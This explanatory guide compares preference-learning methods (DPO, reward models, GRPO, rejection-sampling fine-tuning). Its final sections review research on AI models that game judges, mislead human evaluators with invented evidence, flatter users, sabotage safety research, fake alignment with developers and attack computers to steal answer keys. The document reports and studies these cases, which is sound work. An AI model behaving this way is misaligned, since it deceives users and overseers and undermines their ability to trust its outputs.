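*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason closer to the maze example. A reward model only has to score the finished answer, but a DPO policy also has to account, at every token, for how promising the unfinished answer is, given how the starting model would probably continue it. This makes the policy's target complicated even if people care about only a few things.

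Training a reward model can require fewer comparisons than DPO even when answers are only two tokens long. In one example, only k of d possible features of the first token affect the reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while the DPO policy's error shrinks only in proportion to d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are about 69/n and 1,000/n, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as much data, ignoring constant factors. The better rate depends on a method that is slow to compute, and faster methods have weaker guarantees.

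Shi and colleagues also find that the better method depends on which model is limited. If the reward model is too limited to represent people's preferences but the policy is flexible enough, DPO does at least as well as training with a reward model, because it avoids the reward model's errors. If the policy is the limited one, training with a reward model does at least as well as DPO. Results from small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model matched both predictions.

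### Separating the judge from the fresh answers

Online training adds both a separate judge and new answers. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested how much the judge contributes alone. They trained a reward model on the fixed comparisons and used it to estimate how strongly people would prefer one answer in each pair. They then ran DPO on a mixture of these estimates and the original labels, without any new answers. A larger reward model supplied the original labels in place of human raters, which let the researchers flip some of them to imitate mistakes.

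The figures are average win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The online version had three rounds of new answers.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | DPO with the judge's estimates | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, using the judge's estimates closed about half the gap between ordinary and online DPO. Training with them took 1.55 hours, compared with 0.92 for ordinary DPO and 2.67 for online DPO. The simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which favors a reward model of the same form, so the benefit may be smaller with real people.

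Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on random labels. The implied reward model memorised them, while the separate one did no better than guessing. This supports the idea that a separate reward model tends to learn simpler rules.

### How often to refresh the answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, kept the judge the same and varied how often they updated the model that wrote the answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, scored by a program that checked final answers, and separately on real chat requests, scored by an existing reward model. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers. In the other versions, a newer copy of the model took over at regular intervals.

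The table gives accuracy on 500 mathematics problems and scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, answers never refreshed | 53.7% | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 59.4 | 43.0 |
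| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | no result | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7% | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, refreshed every step | 58.1% | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Refreshing the answers made a large difference, but doing so constantly added little. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing every step, within a margin of error of more than a point. In chat, refreshing every five steps was enough. Refreshing every ten steps did as well on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard it did worse when GPT-4o judged the answers, but the difference was small when an older GPT-4 judged them. Less frequent refreshing lets a developer generate many answers in parallel while training continues, which matters most for large models.

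Some of the chat gains may reflect the reward model's tendency to score long answers higher, although the researchers accounted for length when they chose which version to keep. Training on chat alone also lowered mathematics accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0 percent. A model trained on chat and mathematics together reached 57.3 percent in mathematics and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

These results are consistent with the claim by Swamy and colleagues that fresh answers have no value of their own, because their argument applies only when the judge was trained solely on the fixed comparisons. The program that Lanchantin and colleagues used has an answer key, and their reward model was trained on other data. When either one scores a new answer, the policy can learn something that its old answers did not contain.

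In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of case. Each update moves the model closer to the best policy, so its next answers are more relevant and comparisons between them more informative. Let C measure how poorly the starting model's answers cover those of the best policy. In their simplified setting, reducing the error to ε can take about C/ε² comparisons if all the answers come from the starting model, but only about C log(1/ε) if each updated model generates new ones. For ε = 0.1, these are 100C and 2.3C, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes new preference labels from the true source in every round, so it doesn't solve the puzzle of the fixed dataset.

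### When fresh scoring does worse

Online training depends on the judge being right about answers that nobody has checked. When 45 percent of labels were flipped, Zhang and colleagues' online model won only 11.3 percent of its comparisons, far fewer than ordinary DPO. Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring answers can turn a judge's mistakes into training pairs that look clear-cut, and each round builds on the last.

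A weak judge can make online training less effective than offline training, even without deliberate errors. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a weak model to label preference pairs for a stronger one. On a public set of conversations, offline training scored 61.3 and online training 55.1. The paper's explanation is that the fixed answers were closer to those the weak model had learned to judge.

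*CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on Danish tasks, using the same reward model to score the fixed and the fresh answers. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The paper attributes the online result to training that repeatedly pushed the model towards features that the reward model overrated.

One precaution is to train the judge on the kind of answers it will score. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared judges trained on a chatbot's own answers with judges trained on answers from other models. All became more accurate on held-out answers of the kind they had trained on, but only training on the chatbot's own answers produced a judge that improved the chatbot.

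### Choosing for a particular dataset

The developer with 10,000 pairs of cover letters can hold back 1,000 and use the other 9,000 to train a DPO policy and a separate reward model. Both can then predict the recruiters' choices on the held-back pairs. If the reward model is right 72 percent of the time and the policy's implied reward model 66 percent, the separate model provides information that the policy lacks. The standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points, so a one-point difference would not justify switching from DPO.

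As in the pilot, the developer should also have recruiters judge pairs written by the current model, here the DPO policy, and repeat the comparison on those pairs. Even this test isn't conclusive. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a version of one judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later, more accurate version.

If the reward model does better on both sets, the next step is a single online round. The DPO policy writes several letters for each request, the reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on those pairs. Recruiters then compare the new policy's letters with the old one's, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the new letters, more rounds are worth trying. Results from Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the policy doesn't need to write fresh answers at every training step.

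If the reward model is better only on the old pairs, the developer can use its estimates as Zhang and colleagues did and keep training offline. If it is no better on either set, ordinary DPO is the sensible choice, and any remaining budget should go to paying recruiters to compare the chatbot's latest letters.

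## Choosing between reinforcement learning and training on the best samples

Instead of using reinforcement learning, a developer with a good judge can fine-tune the model on the answers the judge accepts, a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In the invented pilot for the cover-letter assistant, recruiters approved 480 of 1,600 finished letters, so the developer already has 480 good conversations to train on.

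### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

The model writes its own examples, so people don't have to write demonstrations. If the judge made no mistakes and the model copied the accepted answers perfectly, one round of training would raise the success rate to 100 percent on every prompt that had an accepted answer. Real gains are much smaller, especially on new prompts, because the model learns from a limited sample.

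When training on the best samples is repeated, the improved model writes new answers, the judge marks them, and the developer trains again. A prompt that the original model solved once in 200 tries may supply several examples by the second round. Some versions keep training the latest model. Others, such as ReST-EM, train the original model again each round and use the latest one only to write answers, according to Samineni and colleagues.

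Accepted answers come mostly from prompts the model already handles well. In the pilot, the model succeeded in all 16 attempts on eight of the 100 letters. Those eight letters supply 128 of the 480 accepted answers, or 27 percent, although the model has little left to learn from them. The 12 letters on which it always failed supply none. A limit of, say, four accepted answers per prompt would spread the examples more evenly across the letters.

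### What GRPO does with the same verdicts

Unlike one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, GRPO also learns from the rejected answers and keeps sampling new answers from the current model. It skips groups of answers that all get the same score.

GRPO also distributes weight across prompts differently from rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Both methods follow the formula weight × ∇ log π(y | x). Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gives an accepted answer a weight of 1 and a rejected answer a weight of 0, while GRPO uses the advantage as the weight. For eight answers to one prompt, the totals are as follows.

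| Correct answers out of eight | Fine-tuning, weight on correct answers | GRPO, weight on correct answers | GRPO, weight on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.6 | −2.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.6 | −2.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

If a model solves one prompt in seven of eight attempts and another in one of eight, fine-tuning on the correct samples gives the first prompt seven times as much weight as the second. GRPO gives both prompts the same weight.

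### Reducing GRPO to fine-tuning

Samineni and colleagues argue that GRPO amounts to fine-tuning on filtered answers. Their derivation leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that GRPO's limit on probability ratios has no effect because the model has changed little since it generated the answers.

With pass-or-fail rewards, let A₊ be the advantage of each correct answer in a group and −A₋ that of each wrong one. For a group of G answers, sorting them into correct and wrong gives

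∇J = (1/G) × [A₊ Σ₊ ∇ log π(y | x) / |y| − A₋ Σ₋ ∇ log π(y | x) / |y|],

where Σ₊ covers the correct answers, Σ₋ covers the wrong ones, and |y| is an answer's length. The formula is exact for the first update after the model writes the answers. Apart from the weights, the sum over correct answers is what fine-tuning on them would compute. The sum over wrong answers is fine-tuning in reverse, which makes those answers less likely.

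In their experiments, Samineni and colleagues simplified this further by giving correct and wrong answers equal weight, and they sampled from the current model throughout. The figures are percentages of test problems that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved.

| Training | Grade-school mathematics | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 0.1% |
| GRPO | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct and wrong answers | 76.4% | 65.9% |
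| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers only | 76.0% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning with both kinds of answer came close to GRPO in mathematics, including with the larger Qwen3-8B (91.5 percent against GRPO's 92.1). The two methods' results were less close on Countdown.

Part of the equivalence is a matter of naming, because a method that samples fresh answers and makes the wrong ones less likely is already a simple policy gradient method. A more useful comparison for developers is GRPO against fine-tuning on correct answers only. The two were about 3 points apart in mathematics and 18 points apart on Countdown. With a smaller model, however, fine-tuning on correct answers beat GRPO on Countdown, by 44.0 to 37.7 percent.

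### A comparison with the same prompts and verifier

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested whether a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning could match GRPO. The task was to apply a series of steps, such as keeping the even numbers and squaring them, to a range of whole numbers and then report one number, such as the median. Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and the criterion for success before training the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base.

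In the main comparison, both methods used 73 training prompts that the starting model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. Fine-tuning used the correct answers from 192 samples per prompt, all generated by the starting model. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for fine-tuning and only one for GRPO, so poorly chosen fine-tuning settings are unlikely to explain GRPO's lead.

The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems, both when the model always picks the most likely next token and when it samples at random as usual. The last column covers only 100 of those problems.

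| Training | Most likely tokens | One random sample | Solved within 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| Fine-tuning, one round | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Fine-tuning, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

On the main measure, GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than single-round fine-tuning, which did no better than the starting model. Fine-tuning did improve random samples, but so did training with a reward that checked only the answer's format, which raised the score to 60.3 percent.

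About three-quarters of GRPO's gain over the starting model came from hard problems, those the starting model had solved at most once in eight samples. GRPO raised accuracy on these from 29.0 to 52.7 percent, while no version of single-round fine-tuning exceeded 29.7 percent. GRPO did not increase the number of problems solved within 64 tries, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that such training mainly makes a model more reliable.

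GRPO used 19,200 samples and fine-tuning used 14,016, but the extra samples probably don't explain the gap. On two other sets of prompts, where both methods used 19,200 samples, GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points. GRPO's answers were longer, and the token limit cut off more of them. GRPO still leads by 7.8 points if every cut-off GRPO answer is counted as wrong and every cut-off fine-tuning answer as correct. On a separate set of longer problems, the limit cut off so many answers that Chaudhry draws no conclusion.

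Two further rounds of fine-tuning closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30 percent. That figure is rough because Chaudhry added this test after seeing the main results, and because rerunning the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The rest of the gap could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its more frequent sampling, its higher learning rate or its extra samples, which the experiment doesn't separate.

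Fine-tuning took 5.9 GPU-hours, not counting the time spent sampling answers, and GRPO took 25.1. When Chaudhry included the search for good settings and the evaluations, the totals were 26.3 for fine-tuning and 29.4 for GRPO. A developer who has to tune the simpler method may therefore save little GPU time by choosing it.

### Why both results can hold

Samineni and colleagues tested fine-tuning on fresh answers at every stage, and the version that came closest to GRPO also learned from wrong answers. Chaudhry ran a single round, training several times on only the correct answers from the starting model. Chaudhry points out that the results are compatible, because the weaker one came from a method that uses less compute.

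Hard prompts were also underrepresented in the fine-tuning examples in Chaudhry's experiment. In a set of 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, the 34 hard ones supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of accepted answers per prompt might narrow the gap with GRPO, since GRPO gained most on hard problems.

For the cover-letter assistant, it makes sense to fine-tune on the 480 approved conversations first, limiting how many come from each letter, and then rerun the pilot. If the success rate rises, another round is worth trying, unless it rises only on letters the chatbot already handled well. In that case, GRPO would help more.

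### Whether fine-tuning only memorises

In January 2025, Tianzhe Chu and colleagues argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that fine-tuned models tend to memorise their training data, while reinforcement learning teaches rules that carry over to new situations. There is good evidence that what models learn through reinforcement learning can carry over. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (*CEDAR-GRPO*, 2026) trained four models to find the best explanation for some evidence, and all four improved on 11 unseen tasks, including medical diagnosis and debugging. But other experiments from 2026 suggest that fine-tuning often generalises poorly because of the examples developers use.

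*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read both images and text. The researchers had a model answer each training question eight times and grouped the questions by how often it was right. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of examples from each group.

Training on examples that the model had always got wrong raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it on artistic renditions by 14.1. Training on examples that it had sometimes got right and sometimes wrong raised accuracy on both, by 7.3 and 1.4 points. GRPO automatically skips the examples that the model always gets wrong.

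Lu and colleagues removed those examples from the full training set and fine-tuned on the rest. This averaged 62.1 percent accuracy on unfamiliar images and descriptions, compared with 59.5 percent for GRPO and 57.6 percent for fine-tuning on the full set. It was also 3.2 to 4.9 times as fast as GRPO, including the time spent sorting the examples. On familiar photographs, fine-tuning on the full set was still the most accurate.

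Chaudhry expected a similar filter to recover most of GRPO's lead, but fine-tuning on the 73 prompts that passed the filter did no better than fine-tuning on the original 100. The results may differ because the answers came from different sources. Lu and colleagues had a correct label for every image, so fine-tuning forced the model to learn labels it never gave by itself. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model supplies the answers, so a prompt it never solves produces no example and the filter has little to remove.

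The quantity and variety of examples also matter. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning often gets far more data in these comparisons. In their own set-up, reinforcement learning used eight answers per problem, while fine-tuning used one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks.

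Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem fell short of that. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, nearly matched reinforcement learning's score. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers made the scores equal, perhaps because many of the wrong answers contained useful steps. The larger collections included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and models trained on them used those methods more often on new tasks.

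The best mixture of examples generalised better than reinforcement learning, but 90 percent of it came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning. A developer would still have to do that training first.

Answer format may also explain some of the differences. On one multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the starting model scored 9.2 percent and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7 percent. A model fine-tuned on a larger model's solutions scored 1.1 percent, well below random guessing, which suggests it often failed to give its answer in the expected format.

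### Which method forgets less

Training on a new task can make a model worse at others. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task at a time and measured the average drop in performance on the rest, including safety tests. For fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

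| Training task | Fine-tuning, gain on the task | Fine-tuning, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain on the task | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means that the model improved slightly on other tasks. Single-round rejection-sampling fine-tuning also caused more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain. But when Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers before each pass through the data, fine-tuning on the correct ones caused little or no forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of the tests, and a simpler policy gradient method without GRPO's advantage estimates also caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the reduced forgetting to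 training on newly written answers.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation based on how far training moves the model. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 20 percent of the time, another correct answer 2 percent of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. By the KL formula used for the penalty, a model that always gives the common correct answer diverges from the starting model by log 5 (about 1.6), while one that always gives the rare correct answer diverges by log 50 (about 3.9). An expert's examples may teach the rare answer, but reinforcement learning usually settles near the common one because the model samples it more often.

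Across dozens of training runs, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting whichever method they used. In a small image-recognition experiment, they worked out the set of correct labels closest to what the starting model would have given. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

However, KL divergence is probably not the whole explanation. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it didn't always predict forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case in which reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better even though its KL divergence was larger.

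Some of the forgetting blamed on fine-tuning may also be avoidable. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) cites work in which a lower learning rate reduced forgetting without hurting performance on the new task, although Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate did hurt performance. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most of the damage to tokens in the examples that contradict the model's confident predictions, and ignoring those tokens nearly eliminated forgetting. Forgetting also depends on how well the model being trained matches the one that wrote the examples. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on solutions from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

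Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that a model got worse even on some prompts from its training set. In mathematics, these losses offset much of its continued improvement.

Training on the model's own fresh answers seems safer for a chatbot that has to keep its other abilities, and repeated fine-tuning can provide much of that benefit. With any method, the developer should run the same tests of general ability and safety before and after training.

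### The methods compared

Developers often combine these methods. In their survey of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues report that the usual practice with a reliable reward model is to fine-tune first and then use reinforcement learning. They consider fine-tuning essential when the model rarely produces a good answer.

The time judging takes can determine which method to use. Chaudhry's small GRPO run needed 19,200 verdicts. Recruiters who spent one minute on each cover letter would need 320 hours to supply that many, so GRPO is rarely practical without an automatic judge.

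| Method | What it needs | What it costs | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better instructions in the prompt | Someone who can say what a good answer looks like | No training, but a longer prompt for every request | The model can do the task once it knows what to do |
| Best-of-n | A judge that is available for every request | n answers and n verdicts per request | There are few requests, or training is impossible |
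| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples better than the model's own answers | Writing or buying the examples, then a short training run | People or a stronger model can demonstrate the task |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one round | A judge that can certify answers, and a model that sometimes succeeds | One batch of answers and verdicts, then a short training run | A pilot has already produced accepted answers |
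| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, repeated | The same, with a judge available between rounds | A new batch of answers and verdicts each round | The first round helped, or the model must keep its other abilities |
| DPO on fixed pairs | Pairs of better and worse answers | One training run, with no new answers | People can compare answers, and a separate reward model judges no better than the policy |
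| GRPO | A fast judge that stays reliable as answers change, and prompts with mixed results | Thousands of new answers and verdicts, and more complicated software | Simpler methods leave the model unreliable on hard prompts |

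## What goes wrong when the judge can be fooled

A judge that does well in a pilot can still fail later, because the model can learn to produce answers that fool the judge, as with the word "Certainly" in the arithmetic experiment. A judge that is right about 95 percent of ordinary answers may therefore be wrong about most of the answers the model learns to give.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking more strictly, as behaviour that raises the training reward but lowers the true reward, the one developers would be happy to maximise. By this definition, a model can hack a reward without intending to cheat.

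### A slight preference for confident wording

Suppose the cover-letter assistant writes three kinds of letter. Weak letters leave out the relevant experience, accurate letters keep it, and inflated letters overstate it, turning "helped to run a team of five" into "ran a team of five". The judge sees only the shortened letter. It gives weak letters 0, accurate letters 1 and inflated letters 1.2, because the inflated ones sound slightly more convincing. A recruiter who also has the original would approve only the accurate ones.

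In this invented example, each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of letter by the exponential of its score, then rescales the three probabilities so they add up to 100 percent.

| Round | Weak | Accurate | Inflated | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 30% | 2% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 22% | 71% | 7% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3% | 84% | 12% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0% | 67% | 33% | 1.07 |
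| 20 | 0% | 22% | 78% | 1.16 |
| 30 | 0% | 4% | 96% | 1.19 |

For the first four rounds, the letters improve because accurate letters replace weak ones. Once the weak letters are gone, the score can rise only if inflated letters replace accurate ones. The ratio of inflated to accurate letters grows by 22 percent in every round, but in the early rounds the larger improvement from replacing weak letters hides this growth.

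The pilot would probably have missed this. At the start, only 1.2 percent of random pairs (2 × 0.30 × 0.02) matched an accurate letter with an inflated one, so about two pairs in 200 would show the judge's mistake. Random judging errors mostly slow learning, but this error always biases it in the same direction.

### True quality peaks and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a curve at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its score as true quality. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then used the smaller models as judges for reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling.

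The small judge's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score R followed these formulas closely:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the early improvement and β how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) The slope is zero at the peak, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With best-of-n, the whole gain has disappeared by d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

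Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but their true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy was therefore no quicker to exploit the judge, although this result comes from only two models, both small by current standards.

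Noise alone can't easily explain the fall. If the judge's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never drop. As Gao and colleagues note, a drop means that the noise doesn't fit those assumptions or that the judge makes other kinds of errors, such as rewarding features that stop correlating with quality once training pushes them far enough.

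Training directly on preferences does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. The formula that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fit those results.

### When people accept more wrong answers

In that experiment, a model stood in for people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and to argue for its choice. They trained another to write programs.

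The experiments with questions used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programs, the judge ran only the two easiest tests for each problem, which resembles how the human evaluators checked code.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after its reinforcement learning. Official answers and full sets of tests determined which answers and programs were correct.

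| Task and judge used in training | Change in approval | Human verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so its answers to the same problems had become harder to judge. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard.

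The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including quotations with statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied on tests they wrote themselves, all of which wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the likely cause was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

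The result for programs may overstate the danger to a careful developer, who would run more than two tests. The result for questions is harder to dismiss, because companies train on preferences like those from Chatbot Arena. It also means a developer who spot-checks a few answers may be misled as the evaluators were.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept flattery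 in check.

The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the model because of the trial. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was checking the model with the same kind of signal it had just used to train it.

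*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces OpenAI's first statement, attributes the chatbot's flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. A user may enjoy praise for a bad business plan and regret it a year later. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publicly test the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

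A less harmful habit developed in a similar way. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards, with no drop in test scores that would have revealed the problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that a reward model for a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, and that OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of the resulting answers.

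### How learned cheating spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also behaves worse elsewhere. They told the model about several cheats, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its training data, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program with a success code before any test could run.

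The model learned to cheat and also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and faked agreement with its developers' aims. Rogero notes that later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested only the chats would have missed the remaining problem.

The researchers' most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheated but didn't go on to misbehave elsewhere.

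Other groups have reproduced parts of this. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model became more misaligned as it cheated more, and inoculation prompting reduced misalignment to about the level of models that never learned to cheat. They also tried to inoculate a model in advance with about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking favourably. The model then gave favourable answers about reward hacking, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents.

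*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a less consistent effect in four open models. In one test, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One small model framed the colleague in 65 percent of trials, but misbehaved in only 2.5 to 5.5 percent of trials on three other tests.

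These experiments made cheating easy to discover, so they show what can happen but not how often. A more realistic test came in August 2026, when Qi, Wright and colleagues, in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model attacked other companies' computers to steal an answer key, which the version from before this training never did. When no clear grader was present, the trained model appeared well behaved.

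### How often current systems cheat

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates cheating from legitimate help more carefully than most of the other 2026 measurements. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, but contains a planted way to cheat. For example, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. The agent may notice the clue, but reading the file counts as cheating.

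Nine agents took opportunities that researchers had planted at overall rates ranging from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47 percent. The rate also depended on the software around the model. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6 percent with its maker's software and 96.6 percent with a general-purpose alternative. Ordinary work may seldom offer such opportunities.

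*CheatBench* also measures flattery in chat. Models estimate the probability of an event with and without a sign of what the user believes or stands to gain. The score is the shift in the estimate as a percentage of the largest shift possible in that direction. For example, a model whose average estimate rises from 50 to 60 percent when the user expects the event has moved 10 of the available 50 points, so it scores 20 out of 100. Scores ranged from 9 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to 35 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Astra and Fable cheat on nearly half of the benchmark overall, so a low flattery score is little evidence that a model works honestly elsewhere.

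Other tests give different rates of cheating because they offer different opportunities for it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it tested on computer-security tasks tried to cheat. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, 57.1 percent of judges' verdicts found reward hacking. Telling models to avoid strategies that wouldn't generalise lowered that rate by only about 6 percentage points.

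There is less evidence that reinforcement learning itself raises these rates. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6 percent of cases, and R1-Zero, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, did so substantially more often. This one comparison doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning caused the difference, because the models' training differed in other ways too.

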